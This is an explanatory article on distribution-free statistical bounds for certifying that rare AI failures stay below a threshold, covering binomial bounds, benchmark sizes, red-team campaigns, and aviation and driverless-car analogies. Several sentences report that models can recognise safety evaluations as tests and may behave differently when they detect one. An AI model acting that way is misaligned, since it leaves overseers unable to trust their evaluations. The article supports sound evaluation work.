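# Distribution-free bounds for certifying that rare AI failures stay below a threshold

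## What it means to bound a failure rate

Developers test an AI system before release partly to learn how often it will fail once people use it. Several statistical methods turn the test results into an upper bound on the failure rate, with a stated limit on how often the bound will be wrong. The distribution-free ones do this without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of outcomes, which makes them attractive for systems whose behaviour nobody can model well.

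The difficulty is that models handle far more queries in deployment than in safety evaluations. An evaluation usually has hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Users of ChatGPT alone sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models reach more than a billion active users, according to CTV News.

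OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by replaying old conversations. It removes the old model's answer, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts the undesired answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations, but the company does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million. Yet at ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about 250 times a day.

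Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations use unrepresentative prompts and that models can generally recognise these evaluations as tests. A confidence bound accounts for chance variation in a limited sample, but it doesn't correct for unrepresentative prompts or for models recognising the test.

### Threshold, bound and confidence

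The failure rate, written p, is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a defined failure. Evaluators choose both the distribution and the definition. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. For example, a stricter judge (the person or model that labels each output as a failure or not) will produce a higher p from the same outputs.

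The threshold is the highest failure rate at which a developer or regulator will accept the system. Testers cannot observe the true failure rate, p, directly, so they compute an upper confidence bound, U, from the test data. If the whole test were repeated many times, a 95% bound would be at least p in 95% or more of the repetitions, whatever the value of p. Testers certify the system by showing that U is below the threshold.

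If a system's true failure rate p is above the threshold, the system can be certified only when the upper bound U falls below the threshold, and therefore below p. U falls below p in at most 5% of tests, so a system that is too dangerous passes at most 5% of the time.

The 95% describes the reliability of the certification procedure, not the probability that a certified system is safe. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the fundamental confidence fallacy, and they quote Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals, rejecting it outright. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such misreadings in every population that researchers had examined, including people with long experience.

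The 95% describes the procedure before anyone sees the data. Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless interval, which can be adapted to failure rates. Suppose someone ignores the system, rolls a twenty-sided die, and announces an upper bound of 100% on nineteen of the faces and 0% on the twentieth. This is a valid 95% bound because, for any system, the announced number is no lower than the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. But when the twentieth face comes up, nobody should be 95% confident in the 0% bound, which is certainly wrong for any system that ever fails.

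Calculating the probability that a particular system is safe also requires a prior distribution, an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Suppose 1,000 systems are tested and 900 of them have failure rates above the threshold. If 5% of those 900 pass and, because the test is short, only half of the other 100 do, the certified group contains 45 systems above the threshold and 50 that are not. Nearly half of the certified systems are then above the threshold, although every bound came from a valid 95% procedure.

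The guarantee also holds only if nobody chose to report the result because of how it came out. Greenland and colleagues call this assumption crucial and seldom stated. If a developer ran ten independent tests at 95% confidence and published only the best bound, a system whose failure rate is above the threshold could pass up to 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95^10 is about 0.40.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

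Suppose one in 1,000 prompts to a chatbot is risky, a risky prompt produces a failing output one time in 1,000, and other prompts never do.

The per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is the chance that the model produces a failing output when it generates a new answer to a fixed prompt x. Here it is 0.001 for the risky prompts and zero for the rest. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

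The failure rate over inputs is the average of p(x) over the distribution of prompts: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The expected harm is the average loss per use, which equals the failure rate times the average loss per failure. If one use in a million fails and each failure costs $50,000, the expected harm is five cents per use.

The chance of at least one failure in N uses follows from the failure rate. One use avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and N independent uses all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one fails is

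1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million and N is a million uses, the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^N, is very close to 1/e, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

The expected number of failures in this case, Np, is exactly one, but an average of one does not make a failure certain. A footnote in Angell and colleagues, using these same numbers, gets the average right but approximates the probability of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as Np, which is 1. That approximation works only when Np is far below 1. If the chatbot is used a million times a day, it has no failures on about 37 days in 100, exactly one on another 37, and two or more on the remaining 26.

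Solving the formula for p gives a threshold. To keep the chance of any failure in N uses below 5%, p must stay below about 0.05/N. For a single day of 2.5 billion messages, that is one in 50 billion, which is far too low for a replay of a million conversations to certify. A threshold for a mass-market chatbot must therefore allow some failures or rest on evidence other than sampling.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they may come in clusters, for instance when many users copy the same jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). Such clustering makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives, while the expected number of failures stays at Np. The chance of at least one failure never exceeds Np, however the failures depend on one another.

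The formula depends only on the average p, not on how risk is spread over prompts. For n particular prompts, Jones and colleagues multiply together the individual chances of no failure, 1 − p(x), and subtract the product from one. Averaged over independent draws of the prompts, this gives 1 − (1 − p)^n. A second chatbot, in which one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do, has the same failure rate as the first and the same 63% chance of at least one failure. The chatbots differ when somebody sends one prompt repeatedly. A user with a risky prompt needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of a failure on the first chatbot, while on the second the first attempt always produces one.

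*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how published "attack success rates" mix these quantities up. One jailbreak study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% was the share of prompts for which the best-scoring of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% came from a single response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time, so we can't tell from these two figures which method is better.

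Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 responses per prompt from two Llama 2 models under many sampling settings. The single-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the outputs are), while the at-least-once rate climbed. The at-least-once rate depends on how successes are spread across prompts. If a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the others never do, it is still 20% after 49 attempts, but if every prompt succeeds a fifth of the time, it reaches nearly 100%.

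Angell and colleagues found the same gap in models trained to refuse. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and its single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The failure rate in use depends on how often users send such requests, so neither number measures it.

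Disclosures can leave it unclear whether a failure rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were bad, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response. That rate is the one that matters to users, because they receive individual responses.

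### What the sampling has to be like

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses "distribution-free" for guarantees that hold for data from any distribution, without a smoothness condition or parametric model. For pass/fail tests, this generality does not require a looser bound. If the tests are independent and fail at a constant rate p, then p is the only unknown, so a bound that is valid for every p is valid for every distribution.

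Distribution-free bounds still depend on assumptions about sampling. Greenland and colleagues warn that even "non-parametric" methods rely on random sampling or randomisation, which is easy to state but hard to achieve. The bounds usually require tests to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each test is a separate draw from the same distribution. Benchmarks often violate this requirement because they contain many prompts written from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation of outcomes within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rule of thumb and prefers to model the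 dependence directly.

Some methods need only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases does not change their joint distribution. Every i.i.d. sample is exchangeable. A sample of conversations drawn at random without replacement from a fixed log is also exchangeable, although the draws are not independent, since each one changes which conversations remain.

Exchangeable test results can still be very strongly dependent. Suppose a coin toss decides, before testing starts, whether the testers receive a version that always fails or one that never does. Each test has a 50% chance of failure and the outcomes are exchangeable, yet half of all test runs show no failures, however long they last. A formula that assumes independence would give a bound far below 50% after a long run without failures. For this reason, conformal prediction, which needs only exchangeability, gives a guarantee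 about the next case in the sequence rather than about a fixed p.

Under either assumption, the bound applies to the test distribution, from which the test inputs come. Kaur notes that it places no limit on failures under the deployment distribution, that of real inputs, unless some assumption links the two.

### Where heavy tails matter

Heavy tails cannot invalidate a bound on a failure rate. A heavy-tailed quantity has rare values so large that they dominate its mean or variance, and a sample usually misses them. A pass/fail outcome is always 0 or 1, so an unseen kind of failure with probability τ adds at most τ to the rate.

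The severity of a failure has no such limit. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) argues in an appendix that an event with probability τ and loss v/τ contributes v to the expected loss however small τ is, and v can be any number. If τ is one in a million and the loss is $1 billion, the event adds $1,000 to the expected harm of every use, and 10,000 tests will miss it 99% of the time. Until the event occurs in testing, the data put no upper bound on v.

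Angelopoulos and colleagues present the classical form of this result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem, under which any distribution-free confidence interval for the mean of a quantity unbounded in both directions has infinite expected length. A finite bound on expected harm therefore requires a further assumption, such as a cap on the loss or a known limit on its variance. Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that yes/no events and real-world losses have different statistical properties, and that the difference grows when losses follow a power law. A system can meet its failure-rate threshold while most of its expected harm comes from failures that no tester has seen.

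Jones and colleagues find that a few inputs often account for most of the risk, which creates a similar problem. A valid bound on the average per-prompt failure probability still holds, because each probability lies between 0 and 1. But an estimate extrapolated from typical prompts may be wrong, because the test set probably lacks the worst prompts. Repeating the same prompts does not help much. If 0.3% of all prompts always fail, a test set of 1,000 prompts has a 5% chance of including none of them, even if testers run each prompt 10,000 times and collect ten million outputs.

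For any method of bounding failures or harm, it matters how loose the bound is when the method's assumptions hold and what number it gives when they fail. A bound of 100% is always valid but useless, and a loose method may need many times more tests than a tight one to get below the same threshold. When the assumptions fail, the bound is sometimes too wide to certify anything, which wastes tests but doesn't mislead anyone. It is worse when the method gives a small, precise-looking number that is wrong and nothing in the test record reveals the error.

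## A safety benchmark with no recorded failures: exact binomial bounds

AdvBench, a widely cited public benchmark, has 520 prompts designed to get a language model to produce harmful output. Suppose a model answers each prompt once and the judge finds nothing harmful. The observed failure rate is zero, but a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would also show no failures 59% of the time. The exact binomial bound is the failure rate at which a model would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures.

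If the tests are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in 520 tests is (1 − p)^520. This chance is 59% at p = 0.1%, 7% at 0.5% and 0.5% at 1%. Setting it to 5% gives the upper bound U:

(1 − U)^520 = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%,

or about one in 174. A model whose true failure rate is above 0.57% has less than a 5% chance of getting this bound.

For n tests, the formula is U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − U) is close to −U when U is small, U is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 520 prompts, it gives 0.58%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983, though according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* it had appeared in the medical literature by 1975.

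Surgeons, like AI testers, need to limit their estimates of risk for failures they have not observed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. A series of 25 operations with no such outcome gives the limit of 12 in 100.

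### When some prompts fail

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave limits for any number of failures. After k failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound is the U that solves

Σ C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = 0.05, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tests fail. The left side is the chance that a model with failure rate U records k failures or fewer. With k = 0 only the term (1 − U)^n remains, which is the equation above. For other values of k, a computer must find U numerically. The solution is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and a spreadsheet can calculate it.

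One failure in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.91%, and two give 1.21%. With a 1% threshold, the benchmark can therefore certify a model that fails once but not twice. Testers have to fix the number of prompts in advance. If they add prompts after a second failure until the bound drops below 1%, a model whose failure rate is above 1% gets several chances to pass, and the 5% limit on false certification no longer holds.

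After 520 prompts with no failures, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.57%, and no valid 95% bound computed from the failure count can be lower. Suppose a method gave a bound of 0.4% instead. A model with a failure rate just above 0.4% would record no failures about 12% of the time, so the bound would be too low more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. The Clopper–Pearson method nonetheless has a reputation for being too cautious. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculates that its two-sided intervals are wider on average than good approximate intervals by about 1/n, which is 0.19 percentage points for 520 tests.

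Approximate methods can exceed the stated 5% error rate. The Wald interval, which Thulin says appears in virtually every introductory statistics course, adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed failure rate. With no failures, both are zero, so the upper bound is 0% whether the testers ran 520 prompts or five. The Jeffreys bound, a Bayesian method that performs well on average, gives 0.37% for 520 prompts without a failure, but a model with a true failure rate just above 0.37% has about a 15% chance of passing all 520. Some regulators require exact intervals because the error rate of these intervals never exceeds the stated 5%, provided the tests are independent.

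### How much evidence a clean result provides

An upper bound on a failure rate should not be read as an estimate of that rate. If one model has no failures on 52 prompts and another has none on 520, their upper bounds are 5.6% and 0.57%, but the records don't suggest that the first model fails ten times as often. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% bounds to be conservative may give bad results when those bounds feed into later predictions or decisions. Similarly, drug regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects reported only after a drug is on sale, which can make a side effect never seen in trials look more common than it is.

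Kaur takes another approach, which is to measure how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. One is an elevated rate, p_u, and the other an acceptable rate, p_s. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

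Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model has the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would still give the elevated rate a 44% probability after a clean result. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.073, and that probability would be 7%.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean, independent prompts needed to reach a chosen likelihood ratio. Kaur sets these numbers beside the test sizes that keep false certification below 5%:

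| What a clean result must achieve | p_u = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model at p_u has under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the elevated rate fall twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 299 prompts in the top row are also the fewest that give an upper bound below 1% when a test records no failures. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing all 299, and an acceptable model with a 0.5% rate has a 22% chance. A clean result therefore lowers the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 4.5, not 20. A twentyfold drop would take 595 prompts without a failure. The upper bound depends only on a bad model's chance of passing. Kaur's standard also depends on an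 acceptable model's chance, so the two agree only if the acceptable model never fails.

How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur supposes that a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds must then fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. People who disagree about the prior odds or how bad each mistake would be can still agree on an upper bound, because the bound doesn't depend on those judgements. But they still need those judgements to decide about release using the bound.

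### The rates a benchmark can address

Turning the same formula around gives the lowest elevated rate that a benchmark of limited size can address. If testers can afford at most N independent prompts, and want the likelihood ratio to reach τ or lower, the elevated rate must be at least about

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)],

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this minimum is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, even a perfectly clean result will not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

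Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but the limit it sets depends on the number of trials. OpenAI has already replayed 1.3 million conversations, and if those counted as independent trials, the lowest failure rate they could certify would be about one in a million. That minimum is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so reaching one in a billion would take about a thousand times as many.

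A single failure is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₁ is 1.54, which would move someone from even odds to a 61% probability that the rate is elevated. Kaur compares results in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The failure shifts the odds by 0.63 bits, and a clean result shifts them by 0.38. At an elevated rate of 0.01%, the failure shifts the odds by about 26 times as many bits as a clean result does, because a clean result is almost certain at either rate.

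A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate the clean result is stronger, and Kaur uses this to argue against critics who dismiss benchmarks. The argument is weaker than it first appears, because a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Above 0.27%, as Kaur notes, a single failure also favours the acceptable rate. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times, so a single failure favours the acceptable rate over an elevated rate of 1%, and a clean result favours it 1.4 times as strongly.

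These comparisons assume that the question is how often the model fails. If the question is whether it can produce a particular harmful output at all, one reproducible failure is almost enough to show that it can, and a benchmark with no failures provides very little evidence.

Kaur applies the calculations to eight evaluation suites. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the failure rate is 1%. None has enough for a failure rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would show no failures on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time. Even 2,100 prompts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.14%.

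Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. Testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. They would detect it 23% of the time with AdvBench and 59% of the time with the SafetyBench subset. A developer could use AdvBench to certify that a new model fails less than 1% of the time and still have little chance of showing that it is safer than the old one.

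The audit did not test any models. It used only the number of prompts from each suite, and Kaur based the assumed failure rates on sparse published estimates. Kaur trusts the broad conclusion that the suites are large enough for harms at 1% and far too small for harms at 0.01%, but not the exact percentages. The suites also measure different things. XSTest measures unnecessary refusals, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, since the zero-failure formula behind both theorems dates from 1983.

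### Prompts that are not independent

All of these numbers depend on the 520 prompts being independent trials. When prompts share a template, a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A result with no failures is then more likely than the binomial formula implies, so the true bound is higher than 0.57%.

How much higher the bound is depends on what testers are willing to assume. Suppose the 520 prompts come in 26 families of m = 20, and outcomes within a family have a correlation ρ of 0.1. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is then 2.9. Dividing 520 by it makes the benchmark equivalent to about 179 independent prompts and raises the bound to 1.7%. Kaur advises against putting this effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the design effect corrects the variance of the observed rate, not the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur instead recommends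 a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, this model gives a bound of about 1.1%.

The beta-binomial bound is not distribution-free, since it assumes a shape for how failure rates vary between families. Testers can avoid that assumption by counting each family as one trial, which fails if any of its prompts fails. The failure rate per prompt can't exceed the chance that a family contains a failure, so an upper bound on that chance also bounds the rate per prompt. With 26 clean families, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/26), or 11%. It holds for any dependence within families, as long as the families are independent draws. The same 520 clean answers thus support a bound anywhere from 0.57% to 11%, and a reader can't determine which is right from the number of prompts alone.

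Published results rarely include enough information to choose between counting prompts and counting responses as trials. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, four of 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card. Counting prompts as trials gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a bad response. At five responses per prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced from four to 20 bad responses out of 1,640, so the observed rate per response lies between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt went wrong, so responses to the same prompt were clearly not independent.

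### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Human red-teamers usually choose each message based on the last reply rather than working through a fixed list. If an expert sends 100 messages this way, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first attempt.

Counting messages instead can make a weak result look strong. Suppose five experts each send 100 messages and none succeeds. Treating these as 500 trials gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the chance that a message succeeds. Treating them as five trials, one per expert, gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that a campaign succeeds.

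Five failed campaigns may still be good evidence that a model is safe, if the campaigns would usually have succeeded against an unsafe one. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. If each fixed prompt had a 0.1% chance of causing a failure in an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance in an acceptable one, the same reduction would take roughly 4,400 prompts with no failures.

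If q₀ is also 90%, the ratio is one and the failed campaign provides no evidence, because it was equally likely against either kind of model. With q₀ at 85%, five failed campaigns together cut the odds by less than one did in the ninefold example. An attack success rate measured on unsafe models estimates only q₁, so it can't distinguish these cases. Chouldechova and colleagues also conclude, from measurement theory, that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support claims about which system is safer.

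Both rates are hard to measure. To estimate q₁, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. If the tested model behaves differently when it detects a test, an estimate from the reference model will overstate the procedure's sensitivity. Measuring q₀ is even harder, because testers need a model they already know is acceptable. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, since overestimating q₀ gives a failed campaign less weight as evidence.

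### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A tester who can collect 9,000 responses could send 9,000 prompts once each or 90 prompts 100 times each. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for repeating each prompt more often than benchmarks usually do. The experiment tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by risk category. A conventional evaluation with three responses per prompt at temperature zero gave Google's Gemma 3N E4B a safety score of 0.978 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

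Repeating a prompt makes an average more precise without systematically moving it, which counts against Broadwater's claim that shallow testing had hidden this difference. The scoring scheme gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a missing refusal and 0 for harmful or incoherent text. Under this scheme, Gemma's 100-response results average about 0.88. Three responses to each of the same 90 prompts should have averaged close to that, and chance is very unlikely to explain a score of 0.978. Something besides the number of repetitions probably differed between the two runs, perhaps the way responses were scored.

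The results also depend heavily on how failure is defined. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS if incoherent answers count, 11 times as often if they don't, and about four times as often if only harmful content counts. An AI judge assigned the labels, so its errors affect all three ratios.

Repeating a prompt does give much better information about that prompt. Three clean responses bound its failure probability at 63%, while a hundred bound it at 3%. This probability matters when an agent retries the same request or a user keeps pressing "regenerate". Broadwater warns that repeated responses may be correlated, for instance because of temporary conditions on the provider's servers, in which case the binomial calculation is too optimistic even for a single prompt.

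Repeating the same prompts soon adds little information about the failure rate over all prompts. The 9,000 responses come from 90 prompts, each run 100 times. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, and the responses are equivalent to about 178 independent prompts. Running each prompt a million times would raise that only to 180, because the effective sample size cannot exceed P/ρ, where P is the number of prompts and ρ is the correlation. A tester who wants to certify a low failure rate across many kinds of request should therefore use the budget on new prompts, preferably ones that do not share a template.

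## Aircraft software and self-driving cars: how long failure-free testing must run

A few hundred prompts can certify a failure rate of about 1%. Some industries need thresholds millions of times lower, because one failure can kill many people and the equipment runs for a very long time. The best-known example is civil aviation, which requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

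Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this figure is not unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates about 100 million hours, so a system that fails once per billion hours has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet. Each aircraft carries many such systems, and with ten the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

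If each flight hour counts as one use, the 3/n rule gives the length of the test. Certifying a rate below one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine running continuously. The whole fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 900 years. If the fleet flew its full 30 years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 30 times the threshold.

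A good system could also fail this test. If its true failure rate were a tenth of the threshold, it would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 billion hours. A test that allows one failure has to run for 4.7 billion hours.

### Two arguments from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average wait for a failure is 1.14 million years on one machine and 114 years on 10,000 machines. They add that testers can rarely run more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

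Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement still requires impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, so their requirement allows only about three failures per 10^15 inputs. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

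Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, the mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

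Their main argument uses Bayesian statistics. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under a standard way of representing that ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about one chance in a million of running another billion. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion failure-free hours or have strong evidence from a source other than testing.

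Faster testing helps in some cases, because the evidence depends on the number of inputs tested, not the hours spent testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day could meet their requirement after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software receives too many inputs for this to work. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the testing software, including the part that marks each output right or wrong, can be trusted.

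Aviation regulators responded by excluding software faults from the one-in-a-billion requirement. The industry's software standard prescribes good development practice instead of a failure rate because, according to the standard, no available method could estimate the rate of software errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that this is weaker than demonstrating a failure rate. British nuclear guidance instead barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also needed a separate safety system.

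### Why backup versions do not multiply reliability

Engineers often reach very low hardware failure rates by combining several less reliable parts. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in 10^12 executions. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, but testers only have to measure a failure rate of one in a million for each version.

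Everything depends on independence. Without it, the same three versions could have an hourly failure probability anywhere from zero to about 0.5%. (Butler and Finelli give a rougher upper limit of 1%, but each system failure requires at least two versions to fail, which halves it.)

Versions fail together partly because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, even though the teams never communicated and shared errors only by chance.

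Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from this and similar experiments that extra versions improve reliability, but by much less than one would expect from multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

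Testing cannot establish that software versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Testers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

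### What driverless miles now support

Road deaths are more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, so the threshold for cars is easier to test. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries needs only 3.9 million miles without one.

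These are minimum distances. If one death occurs during testing, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and if two occur, to about 578 million. Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds, would require 11 billion miles, which would take the 100-car fleet about 500 years.

Jones (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, mailing-list post, 2025) calls this kind of calculation silly because nothing limits a fleet to 100 cars. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A larger fleet does shorten the testing time, but it must still cover the same number of miles. Kalra and Paddock also wanted evidence before release, and putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to a release.

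Commercial service has since provided the mileage. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in just over 1,000. This 82% reduction is far too large to be due to chance. The human figure includes a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

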